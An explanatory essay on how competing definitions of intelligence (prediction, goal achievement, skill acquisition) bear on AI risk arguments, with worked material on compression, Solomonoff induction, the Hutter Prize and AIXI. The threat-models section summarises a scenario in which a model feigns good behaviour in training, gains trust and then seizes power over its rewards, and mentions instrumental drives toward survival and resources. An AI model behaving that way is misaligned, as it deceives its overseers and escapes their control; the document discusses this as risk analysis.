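# How the definition of intelligence shapes AI threat models and forecasts

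## What a definition of intelligence is and what can depend on it

Neither psychologists nor researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have an agreed definition of intelligence. This does little harm in much technical work, since engineers can build and test a system without defining intelligence. It matters more in the study of AI risk, which asks whether and how advanced AI could do serious damage, because many claims in that field use the word. These include claims that AI systems are becoming more intelligent, that a very intelligent system would be hard to control, and that machines will pass human intelligence by a certain year.

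People who make claims about intelligence may mean different things by the word. Some define it as the ability to predict data, or equivalently to compress it (the prediction definition). Others define it as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments (the goal-achievement definition), and still others as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills (the skill-acquisition definition). Pluralists doubt that there is one thing to define. They think the word covers many abilities that nobody can rank on a single scale.

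### Three imagined systems

Suppose an engineer has three machines to compare.

One is a text predictor. Given the opening of any document, from a recipe to a physics paper, it assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and the actual next word is nearly always among the words it rated most likely. It does nothing else, and it has no preferences about what happens in the world.

A second system is an agent trained by trial and error to finish long tasks. It can usually complete a month's work, such as moving a hospital's records to new software or negotiating a supply contract. It needed millions of practice attempts to learn to do this, and it is mediocre at predicting the next word of a random document.

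The remaining machine is a learner with almost no knowledge. It was trained on little text and could not do a day's office work, but it can learn to play an unfamiliar game well within minutes.

Under the prediction definition, the text predictor is by far the most intelligent of the three, because the learner lacks the facts that make text predictable and the agent never needed most of them. Under the goal-achievement definition, the agent ranks first because it succeeds at the widest range of things, while the predictor attempts none of them. Under the skill-acquisition definition, the learner ranks first because a system's abilities are judged relative to the practice that went into them, so the agent's millions of attempts count against it. People using different definitions could therefore rank the three systems differently while agreeing on every fact about them.

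The ranking of the agent and the learner could change, because a quick enough learner would also achieve goals in places it had never seen. Legg and Hutter (2007) raise the same problem in *Universal Intelligence*, the best-known statement of the goal-achievement definition. They ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, given that the child adapts faster but the adult makes fewer mistakes. They attribute the disagreement to time scale, meaning whether a system must handle a task at once, after a short period of learning, or only eventually. Testing the machines on their first morning will favour the agent, but testing them after a year of new tasks may not.

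*tufazip* (He, 2026) describes a working program, similar to the text predictor, that compresses one billion bytes of Wikipedia to about 105 million, including everything needed to unpack them. The program predicts each next piece of text and uses fewer bits to encode the pieces it rated more likely. The paper calls compression of a single file a limited but concrete measure of intelligence.

### How developers train real systems

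Most current systems are mixtures. Developers build a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. It guesses what comes next at each point in an enormous body of writing, and after each batch of guesses the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the true continuations more likely. Researchers track progress with the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. Perplexity is the same measure in another form. A model that has only been through pretraining is close to the imagined text predictor.

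Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes later, and it rewards a system for the results of what it does rather than for how closely its output resembles existing text. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the behavior that led to high scores more likely. The grader may be a person comparing answers or an automatic check, such as a test of whether code runs correctly. With enough RL on long tasks, a text predictor starts to become something like the imagined agent.

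An agent here is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. Other sources use the term differently. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) requires only that the system sense and act on its surroundings in a continuous loop, which a thermostat arguably does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, uses the term for commercial products that, unlike earlier text and image generators, can act directly on the systems they connect to.

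Neither stage of training directly targets the ability to learn new tasks quickly. Models can learn some new tasks from a few examples in a prompt, but researchers dispute how far that ability goes. A developer can therefore call a model "more intelligent" because it has lower loss, completes more tasks or learns faster, and readers can't tell from the phrase alone which of these is meant.

### Definition, measure and theory

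A definition fixes what a word means, a measure is a procedure that yields a score, and a theory explains what causes the score. Human intelligence testing illustrates the difference. In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet used a measure that gave children thirty short tasks, such as counting coins and comparing weights, and compared their results with those of other children of the same age. People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others, and psychologists proposed different theories to explain this pattern. Charles Spearman explained it by a single general ability, while Louis Thurstone preferred seven primary ones. They could have tested the same child and agreed on the scores while disagreeing about what caused them.

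In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as "what is measured by intelligence tests." Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, uses the Flynn effect, a rise in average test scores of roughly 5 to 25 points a generation, to show a problem with this definition. If Boring is right, people have become that much more intelligent. Many researchers do not believe this, which makes sense only if they mean something by "intelligence" besides the test score.

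A measure can also depend on a theory without anyone noticing. Legg and Hutter point out that IQ tests rely on the assumption that the test taker is not just a collection of special-purpose routines for answering IQ questions. This assumption is safe for people, but a machine could be such a collection and earn a respectable score while being next to useless at anything else. Its score on the same test would have a different cause, and so would not support the same conclusions. The same three levels apply to each definition of machine intelligence.

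| Definition | A possible measure | A question for theory |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Loss on text the model has never seen | Do good predictions come from a grasp of what the text describes, or from stored patterns? |
| Goal achievement | Share of long, varied tasks that the system finishes | Does success come from general planning, or from practice on similar tasks? |
| Skill acquisition | Number of rounds a system needs to master an unfamiliar game | Which prior knowledge makes quick learning possible? |

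Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, urge AI researchers to separate conceptual debates (does this definition capture what we care about?) from operational ones (does this test measure it?). Their example is text that demeans social groups. Before counting it, someone has to choose the groups and list the phrasings that count as demeaning, and people without technical training may have useful opinions on both choices. Test designers often skip this work. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks, the standard task sets developers use to score models, and found that more than half used a contested definition of the ability being tested or did not define it.

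This doesn't mean the field must find the true definition first. Chen borrows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's view that a proposed definition of a vague everyday word can be more or less satisfactory, but never right or wrong. Carnap judged such definitions by their similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, usefulness in stating general laws and, last, simplicity. He had found similar confusion over "probability", which some writers used to mean the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis and others used to mean the long-run frequency of an event. Carnap held that no broader concept could cover both.

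*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues more strongly for agreement, because without a clear notion of intelligence, evaluations are scattered across tasks and research programmes and their results do not build on one another. This is a good reason for authors to say what they mean by intelligence, but a weaker reason for everyone to mean the same thing, since probability theory has worked well enough with two concepts called "probability".

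### How a definition can bring a conclusion with it

The choice of definition affects which claims about AI systems need evidence, though it doesn't change the systems themselves. Under the goal-achievement definition, "a more intelligent system gets more of what it aims at" is true by definition. Legg and Hutter similarly say that a system with a high score on their measure must work well in a wide range of environments, because that is what the score measures. Under the prediction definition, the same sentence is an empirical claim that could be false. The imagined text predictor has no aims, so a better version of it need not get more of anything.

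The need for evidence has only moved, however. Consider a short argument:

- AI systems are becoming more intelligent.
- A more intelligent system gets more of what it aims at.
- So AI systems will get more and more of what they aim at.

If intelligence means prediction, falling loss supports the first line, but the second line needs separate evidence. If intelligence means achieving goals, the second line is true by definition, but falling loss doesn't support the first until someone shows that better predictors finish more tasks. Either definition leaves one claim to establish empirically. A speaker who uses one definition to support the first line and the other to support the second makes the mistake of skipping that work.

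Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence requires "grounding", a connection between symbols and the things outside them that give them meaning. They define intelligence by four properties, which are motivation, prediction, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. They say that prediction doesn't need grounding but motivation does, because a purely predictive model doesn't order states into good and bad. A reader who defines intelligence as prediction can therefore accept nearly every step of their argument and still reject the conclusion that intelligence requires grounding. They concede that other readings of their terms could lead to other conclusions.

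### Threat models, forecasts and four arguments

Definitions of intelligence affect the debate about AI risk mainly through threat models and forecasts. A threat model is an account of how an AI system could cause harm, including what it must be able and inclined to do. The term comes from computer security, where it describes what an attacker might try, but in AI safety the danger may come from the system itself, with no human attacker. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises one such account, published by the researcher Ajeya Cotra in 2022. Cotra argues that, unless developers take specific countermeasures, the most straightforward way of building advanced AI could produce a model that feigns good behaviour in training, wins people's trust, and after its release seizes power to control its own rewards permanently. This threat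 model requires a system that understands its situation, plans far ahead and has goals of its own. By contrast, a criminal who asks a chatbot for working attack code supplies the goals, so the chatbot needs the relevant knowledge but no goals of its own.

A forecast states that some event will happen by some date, usually with a probability attached. Observers must be able to recognise the event when it happens. "AI will exceed human intelligence by 2035" doesn't meet this requirement, because the text predictor might satisfy it years before the agent did, and the learner might satisfy it while still unable to write a letter. Chen makes a similar complaint about the singularity, the hypothesis that relations between people and machines will change drastically once AI surpasses human intelligence. Many believe in it, Chen says, but nobody can say clearly how wide the gap between AI and human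 intelligence is or where AI now stands.

Most of these threat models and forecasts rest on four arguments. The scaling argument is that larger training runs reliably make better predictors, that better predictors are more capable, and that further scaling will therefore lead to very capable systems. The agency argument is that systems that become intelligent enough will also develop goals of their own. The instrumental convergence argument is that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar means, such as survival and resources. The takeoff argument is that AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time, because intelligent systems would build more intelligent ones.

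Evidence for scaling is mostly measurements of prediction, while instrumental convergence assumes agents that already pursue goals. Getting from that evidence to instrumental convergence requires a further argument, and the argument from agency is an attempt to provide one.

### Seventy definitions and three families

There are many more than three definitions of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, listed about seventy, with 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They thought many of these expressed the same idea in different words, and they distilled the common features into the goal-achievement definition. They also acknowledged that it is hard to call any one definition objectively correct.

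Their summary fits some entries better than others. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow's "capacity to acquire capacity" and the AI researcher Roger Schank's "getting better over time" are closer to skill acquisition. None of the entries mentions prediction. Legg and Hutter did discuss text compression in their longer paper of the same year, but as a test of intelligence. They doubted that a powerful compressor would easily become a general-purpose AI. They said of another test, in which the system could not influence its surroundings, that success in the real world takes more than "an insightful spectator".

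Researchers are still proposing new definitions of intelligence. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) defines it as the ability to produce new examples of a concept after seeing some. Under this definition, a program whose pictures pass for the work of a particular animation studio is intelligent with respect to that style.

For AI risk, three families of definitions matter most, because each corresponds to something that developers train for or test and to a step in the arguments about danger. Pretraining improves prediction, which is where the scaling argument begins. RL rewards goal achievement, which a threat model like Cotra's requires. Efficient learning bears on whether a system can cope with situations that its training never covered, which affects both how fast a takeoff could go and what a forecaster should expect from a model that does well on familiar tests. Other definitions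 in the collection help less. The psychologist Lewis Terman called intelligence "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", which, as Legg and Hutter observe, only moves the problem to the meaning of abstract thinking. Another definition, inspired by the work of the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley, is that intelligence consists in finding representations that make later learning easier. This ability may prove important for how well systems generalise, but it is much harder to measure than loss or finished tasks, and none of the four arguments depends on it.

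## Intelligence as compression and prediction

People who define intelligence as prediction argue that guessing the next word well requires understanding the subject, even though it sounds like a much smaller achievement. A predictor soon learns the easy guesses, and improving further depends on knowing what the text is about. Suppose a textbook contains the line "347 × 29 = 10,063". A predictor that has learned only what numbers usually look like will spread its probability over thousands of possible answers, while one that can multiply will put nearly all of it on the right one.

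Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote *Universal Intelligence*, gives a longer example in *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, the question-and-answer page for the Hutter Prize, which he funds. He removes twelve words from a Wikipedia passage about HTML, XML and related markup languages. Two of the gaps can be filled by matching patterns, because the same pair of names appears earlier in the passage. Another requires grammar to put a verb in the right form. Another requires counting, because the missing word is "two" and a list of two items follows. A few more require knowledge of markup languages. Hutter concludes that a program that restores missing text as well as a person does should count as understanding the text equally well.

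Mahoney (2006) argues in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* that perfect text prediction would be enough to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If a machine could compute the probability that people would write any given passage, it could divide the probability of a question followed by a certain answer by the probability of the question alone. The result is how often people would give that answer, so a machine that picked its answers at these rates would answer as people do. The argument does not establish how much of this ability a good but imperfect predictor would have.

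People seem to be a counterexample because they understand text well but can't compress it efficiently. Mahoney replies that a compressor must estimate how likely different strings are, then use those estimates to assign codes that a second copy of the program can reverse exactly. The coding is easy to do on a computer, but the estimating is hard. People are good at estimating, and see at once that "roses are red" is more likely than "roses are rod", but their estimates are imprecise and change over time, so no decoder could reproduce them.

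### From probabilities to bits

The link between prediction and compression is exact. If a predictor gives probability p to the symbol that comes next, encoding that symbol takes −log2 p bits, a quantity known as its surprisal. A symbol with probability 1/2 takes one bit, one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten, and one with probability 1 takes none. The formula uses a logarithm because the probabilities of successive symbols multiply while the lengths of their codes add.

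The table compares three predictors on a file of 1,000 symbols, with 900 ones and 100 zeros in no particular order. Each predictor's probabilities stay fixed throughout the file.

| Probability given to a one | Cost of each one | Cost of each zero | Whole file | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1,000 bits | 2 |
| 90% | 0.15 bits | 3.32 bits | 469 bits | 1.38 |
| 99% | 0.01 bits | 6.64 bits | 677 bits | 1.60 |

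The 90% predictor is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match the actual frequencies, and it needs less than half as many bits as the 50% predictor. The 99% predictor uses slightly fewer bits than the 90% predictor for each 1 but many more for each 0. A predictor that gave 0s no chance would need infinitely many bits.

The average number of bits per symbol is the cross-entropy, here 0.469 for the calibrated predictor. Pretraining reduces this loss, although developers usually compute it with natural logarithms, which changes only the units. Perplexity is 2 raised to the cross-entropy in bits. It is the number of equally likely options that would be just as hard to predict, so a coin toss has a perplexity of 2 and a perfectly predictable text has a perplexity of 1.

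Arithmetic coding turns these code lengths into a compressed file. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the predictor's probabilities. With the 90% predictor, a one gets the part from 0 to 0.9 and a zero gets the rest. If the first symbol is a one, the coder keeps the part from 0 to 0.9 and divides that in the same proportions. After the sequence one, one, zero, the interval has shrunk to 0.729 to 0.81. Its width is 0.081, which is the probability that the predictor gave to this sequence (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1).

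At the end, the coder stores just enough binary digits to identify the final interval, and a narrower interval takes more digits. The decoder runs the same predictor, makes the same divisions, and reads off each symbol from the part that contains the stored number. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) that the result is at most two bits longer than the total surprisal. The file of 1,000 symbols therefore shrinks to about 470 bits.

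Any compressor can also be used as a predictor, by treating a continuation as twice as probable for each bit saved in storing it. Delétang and colleagues used the ordinary file compressor gzip in this way to generate text, images and sound, though the images were very noisy.

*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Pass, 2026) shows that next-word predictors are equivalent to compressors that preserve the order of their inputs, with a gap of no more than two in their error. It also shows that the equivalence fails for compressors in general if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptography depends on them. The phrase "prediction, or equivalently compression" is therefore accurate for language models with arithmetic coding, but probably not for every compressor.

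### Solomonoff induction

Even the calibrated predictor in the table may have missed a pattern. If every tenth symbol in the file is a zero, a predictor that detects this needs almost no bits to encode the remaining zeros in those positions. But many patterns fit any finite stretch of data, so a general predictor needs a rule for choosing among them. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a rule in 1964.

Solomonoff induction treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data came from. It drops the programs whose output disagrees with the data so far and gives each of the others a weight of 2^(−length), where the length is in bits. A program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. Solomonoff induction then predicts the next symbol by combining the remaining programs' predictions according to their weights. For example, "Repeat nine ones and a zero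 forever" is a short program. "Do that 100 times and then print only zeros" fits the first 1,000 symbols equally well, but it needs extra instructions and so gets less weight.

In the more general version that Delétang and colleagues describe, each program is itself a predictor. Solomonoff's predictor then gives a sequence x the probability

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · q(x),

where the sum runs over all programs q, ℓ(q) is a program's length in bits and q(x) is the probability that it gives to the sequence. Since the sum can't be smaller than any one of its terms, it follows that

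−log2 S(x) ≤ −log2 q(x) + ℓ(q).

The total loss of Solomonoff's predictor, in bits, exceeds that of any rival program by at most that program's length. If a 500-bit program predicts a sequence perfectly, Solomonoff's predictor will have a total loss of at most 500 bits, even over a trillion symbols, so it must soon predict almost perfectly too.

No computer can run this procedure. Compressing a string perfectly means finding the shortest program that prints it, and the length of that program is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. Mahoney repeats the standard proof that no program can compute this length for every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could search for the first string whose complexity is at least 10,000 bits and print it. But that longer program would still be much shorter than 10,000 bits, so the string's complexity would be less than 10,000 bits, which is a contradiction.

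Short descriptions can also exist without being findable in practice. In another of Mahoney's examples, someone encrypts a billion zero bytes with the password "foobar". The result has a very short description, but to anyone without the password it looks like pure noise, and compressing it would amount to breaking the cipher. Solomonoff induction thus gives the prediction definition an ideal that real systems can only approximate. (Hutter later added a rule for choosing actions to Solomonoff's predictor, which gave an ideal agent called AIXI.)

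### Contests in compressing Wikipedia

Hutter and Mahoney set up competitions based on the theory. The Hutter Prize began in 2006 with 100 million bytes of Wikipedia, and since 2020 entrants have had to compress a billion-byte file called enwik9 without losing any characters. An entrant who beats the record by some percentage wins that percentage of a nominal €500,000. According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set the latest record, 110,793,128 bytes, in September 2024, and winners have received €29,945 in all.

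Much more compression may be possible. Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text, and estimated from the results that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per character. Hutter calculates from the lower figure that people might in principle compress the file to 75 million bytes.

The score includes the size of the program that unpacks the file, and this is the most important rule for prediction. Without it, an entrant could submit an empty archive and a decompressor that contains all of enwik9. At the other extreme, a tiny program with no model of the text would save nothing. A good entry falls between these extremes, with a model that saves more space in the archive than it adds to the program.

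Mahoney's contest uses the same file but has looser hardware limits and no prize money. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* lists nncp, a neural network program, as the leader in March 2026, with 107,261,318 bytes. The familiar gzip needs about 323 million.

### Language models as compressors

Delétang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested how well existing language models compress data they were not built for. The largest model, Chinchilla 70B, has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from books, web text and code. They took a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, cut the data into 2,048-byte pieces, and used the model's predictions to compress each piece with arithmetic coding.

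Chinchilla shrank the Wikipedia text to 8.3% of its original size. The paper's abstract reports that it also shrank the images to 43.4%, against 58.5% for the image format PNG, and the speech to 16.4%, against 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. The detailed results give worse figures for Chinchilla, 48.0% for images and 21.0% for speech, but it beats PNG and FLAC on either set of figures. Random data, which nothing can compress, ended up at 100.8% of its original size.

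Chinchilla had probably not seen images or audio in training. Its predictions improved as it got further into each piece of data, although its parameters stayed fixed, so it was picking up regularities in the pixels and sounds as it processed them. Small networks trained only on Wikipedia couldn't do this. One with 3.2 million parameters compressed Wikipedia to 17% of its original size but more than doubled the size of the images.

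However, these figures leave out the size of the model. Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes. If they are counted as part of the compressed file, as they would be in the Hutter Prize, the "compressed" images are 140 times larger than the originals. Delétang and colleagues also found that each amount of data has a best model size, beyond which the added parameters take up more space than they save.

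Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, repeated the experiment with text that the models almost certainly hadn't seen. The models were from the Qwen3 series, released a year earlier, and the text included a megabyte of news articles from 2026 and an encyclical that Pope Leo XIV published that May. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte. On the news articles, the conventional compressor zstd needed 2.47 bits per byte, the smallest Qwen3 model (600 million parameters) needed 0.80, and the largest that Greene tried (14 billion) needed 0.60. All the compressors did poorly on James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, where even the 14-billion-parameter model needed 1.87.

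Including the parameters raises the smallest model's compressed size on the news text from 0.80 to 4,801 bits per byte. The parameters' size is fixed, though, and Greene estimates that this model would start to compress better than zstd at about 2.88 gigabytes of similar text.

A compressor can also avoid storing the network's parameters by training the network while it compresses the file. It starts with an untrained network, which predicts each stretch of text before training on it. The decompressor starts with an identical network and trains it on the text it has just recovered, so the two networks stay the same throughout. The size of the compressed file is then the sum of all the losses during training, or the area under the training curve. Merely memorising earlier text does little to shrink the file, because the compressor encodes each stretch before the network trains on it.

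Tommy He's program *tufazip* combines the two approaches. Its network of 163 million parameters does most of its learning while the program works through the file, but it gets a head start from a smaller network that He trained beforehand. The smaller network is included in the entry, compressed to 4.33 million bytes, and saves more space than it takes up. On 7 September 2026 the program took second place in Mahoney's benchmark, using about 1.9 million fewer bytes than nncp had needed in March.

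### Does a good compressor do anything else?

Mahoney concedes that the rules would allow a program to hold the record for enwik9 and be useless for everything else. But he expects entrants to write programs that learn from any text, because the alternative is to put in knowledge of language by hand, which people had tried for 50 years without success. In the lecture slides *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) suspects that recent entries fit this one file too closely, and asks whether they pick up grammar and meaning or just formatting. Hutter's answer to this kind of concern is that enwik9 holds about as much non-visual knowledge as an average adult, so fitting a program to it means fitting it to the human world. This argument works only if programs gain their advantage from the knowledge in the file, which Fraser doubts.

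*Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an undated essay, objects instead that counting a model's size against its score keeps out the systems that matter. It calculates that a model that is one terabyte larger than its rival and saves an extra 0.01 bits per byte would have to compress about 800 terabytes of text to offset its size. The essay says the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years. Its proposed replacement would allow large models and score them on future changes to Wikipedia, which no model can have memorised.

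Greene's test already works somewhat like this, and it suggests that the objection applies more to contests with a single fixed file than to the prediction definition. But fresh text doesn't remove the problem entirely, because someone still has to choose it. Haddadi and Teahan, in *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models with Traditional Compression Algorithms*, tested a small Llama model on eight languages and found that traditional compressors beat it considerably. Relative to the best of them, the model did more than three times worse on the other languages than on English. A system can therefore look more or less intelligent depending on the language of the test, and the definition doesn't specify which language to use.

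### Trivial details and important ones

Compression counts every bit equally, whether or not the symbol it encodes matters to anyone. If a medical text gives a dose as 10 mg, a model that assigns a higher probability to 100 mg may need only a few extra bits to encode the correct dose. Mahoney points out that if there are 1,000 ways to phrase an idea, encoding the choice among them takes about 10 bits. A model's compression score could therefore depend more on predicting an author's style than on getting the dose right.

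Hutter replies that unpredictable detail lengthens every entry by the same amount and so can't change the ranking. He also says that apparent noise may carry information. Typing errors that swap y and z, for instance, are a clue to the writer's keyboard layout and so to the country. The first reply holds for pure noise, but not for details that are trivial and predictable. About a quarter of enwik9 consists of tables, links and other markup, and an entrant can rank higher by compressing these better without any gain in knowledge.

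Some recent work tries to separate structure from noise. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Wilson, 2026) proposes a measure of how much an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, excluding whatever looks random to that observer. *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression* (Conklin, 2026) describes pretraining as a process that discards information, and finds that a pretrained model can come close to the theoretical limit for keeping only what helps predict the text that follows. Both papers make it easier to describe what a model has learned beyond noise, but neither shows whether what it learned is important. It is hard to see how a measure of prediction could, since importance depends on what someone wants to do with the prediction.

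### Prediction without action

Many people will hesitate to call something as idle as the imagined text predictor highly intelligent. Chen thinks predictive definitions explain intelligence well, but objects that they leave out how predictions lead to behaviour or benefits. Chen's own definition therefore combines the ability to predict accurately and to gain from the predictions. Case and Danger make a similar distinction in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program solves visual puzzles by looking for the short program that best accounts for the examples. It uses compression to judge which of two candidates is better, but needs a separate search to find candidates.

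Hutter defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and treats compression as one of its two main ingredients, the other being the pursuit of whatever the agent values. He considers prediction the difficult part, and decision theory explains how to turn good predictions into good actions. Someone who defines intelligence strictly as prediction can argue that acting is a different ability, and that a system can be intelligent without acting. That position is consistent, but knowing that a system is intelligent is then less help in predicting what it will do. The gap between predicting and acting may also be small in practice, because Mahoney's ideal predictor can already answer questions, and a model that predicts what a person would do next can imitate someone with goals.

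### The risk picture

Under the prediction definition, AI becomes more intelligent gradually. Training lowers the loss in many small steps, and in Greene's tests, Qwen3 models with 600 million, 4 billion and 14 billion parameters needed 0.80, 0.66 and 0.60 bits per byte of news text. On this view, an observer can track progress with a single number and extend the curve to guess how intelligent the next model will be. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) gives this some support, as it found that models that compress text better also tend to score higher on benchmarks. The observer has to keep the test text fixed and out of the training data.

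A model may have abilities that nobody has discovered yet. Chinchilla could compress images from the day its training ended, but its developers had no reason to look for this ability, and researchers discovered it only when they fed the model pixels and attached an arithmetic coder. Similarly, a model that has learned to predict millions of technical documents may contain knowledge that its developers never ask for but a later user does. This matters most for misuse, such as when a criminal asks a chatbot for attack code.

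Average loss is a poor guide to specific dangerous abilities. If one byte in a million of the test text concerns a dangerous technique, and is about as hard to predict as any other byte, then a model that halves its loss on that subject lowers its average loss by only about half a millionth.

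## Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

A goal-based definition of intelligence has to cover agents that differ in almost everything, including their goals, so Legg and Hutter describe every situation in the same minimal terms. At each step, the agent sends an action to its environment, which returns an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how good the agent's situation is.

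One example is a game with two coins. Each round, the player guesses how many will land heads and wins a dollar for guessing correctly. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, because that guess is right half the time, while zero and two are each right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a good player will notice and change its guess.

The agent doesn't know the goal in advance. Animal research is similar, because experimenters can't explain a task to a rat and have to reward the right behaviour instead. In a narrow sense the agent's goal is always to collect reward. But an environment can reward anything, such as winning at chess or getting out of a maze, so a tester can give the same agent a new goal by changing the environment.

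### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The score is therefore a weighted sum of the agent's results, and each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight.

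Calculating V requires deciding how much weight to give early rewards relative to late ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds, earning only 0.2 in each, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds, the first agent has about 90 points and the second has 36. After 1,000 rounds, the second leads by 936 to about 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a round at which to stop counting by including only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Rewards in such an environment must eventually shrink or stop, and how fast they do so determines how much an agent can gain by giving up early rewards for later ones.

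The formula needs weights because there are infinitely many environments, and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They want agents that reason this way to do better on average, even though such reasoning sometimes fails. Suppose someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for answering yes and loses it for answering no. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will be answering yes every time, but the questioner plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might survive by luck. The game needs a longer program with the shooting rule than without it, so that version has less weight, and luck of this kind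 adds little to an agent's score.

A simple environment is not necessarily easy, and an environment with extremely complicated observations is still easy if the agent gets full reward whatever it does.

Legg and Hutter's measure gives higher scores to agents that do well in many environments. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would do very well in the chess environment and badly elsewhere, so they rank it below a basic program that only records which action has earned the most reward after each observation. The measure also depends only on an agent's results, so a machine that looked up every answer in an impossibly large table would score as well as one that worked the answers out.

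One can accept the verbal definition without the formula. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses linking intelligence to performance in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) point out that adding up results from different environments assumes the results are comparable.

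### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter (2003) describes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. It adds planning to Solomonoff induction. For each available action, AIXI works out what every environment that fits its experience might return, what it would do next, and so on into the future. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward, weighting the environments as Solomonoff induction weights programs.

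Planning for later rewards matters as well as predicting. In another of Legg and Hutter's environments, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and then slide down for a much larger one. An agent that predicted perfectly but cared only about its next reward would stay at the bottom forever.

Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had designed to reflect AIXI's equations. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that the measure is good.

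Like Solomonoff induction, AIXI can't run on any computer. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes a working approximation called MC-AIXI-CTW, which uses a faster prediction method and samples possible futures instead of examining them all. The intelligence score is also uncomputable, because it depends on K. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it by running an agent in many randomly generated environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) sets out to build a practical test.

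### Two agents and three environments

A toy case with only three environments shows how the weights work.

| Environment | Program length (K) | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Third | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Agent A scores 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525 and agent B scores 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.55, so B is slightly more intelligent.

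If the shortest program for the second environment has three bits instead of two, the environment's weight falls to 0.125, which lowers A's score by 0.025 and B's by 0.1. A now leads by 0.50 to 0.45, although each agent's behavior and reward in every environment are unchanged.

A change like this requires no new facts about the environment, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter count bits on a fixed universal computer, which they call the reference machine. Another machine might need more instructions to describe the second environment, or might have a single built-in command for it.

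### The choice of reference machine

Changing the reference machine has a limited effect on Solomonoff's predictor. If a 10-bit program lets the new machine simulate the old one, switching adds at most 10 bits to the length of any program, and so at most 10 bits to the bound on the predictor's total loss. In the Legg-Hutter sum, the same 10 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand, and no later data corrects this change.

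In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that, on some reference machines, an agent that does nothing gets almost as high a score as any agent can. Such a machine puts most of the weight on one environment, which acts normally as long as the agent does nothing but gives zero reward forever once the agent does anything else. The same construction works for any other behaviour that a program could carry out.

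An AIXI built on such a machine will comply with the threat. Suppose it considers the peculiar environment 100 times as likely as all the normal ones together. It then expects at most about 1% of the maximum reward if it departs from the enforced behaviour, so it conforms as long as it expects more than that from conforming. It never learns that the threat was empty, because it would have to depart to find out. Leike and Hutter give the example of a task that rewards guessing the next bit correctly. If the enforced behaviour gets only every third bit right, AIXI will also get a third of them right, which is worse than guessing by coin toss.

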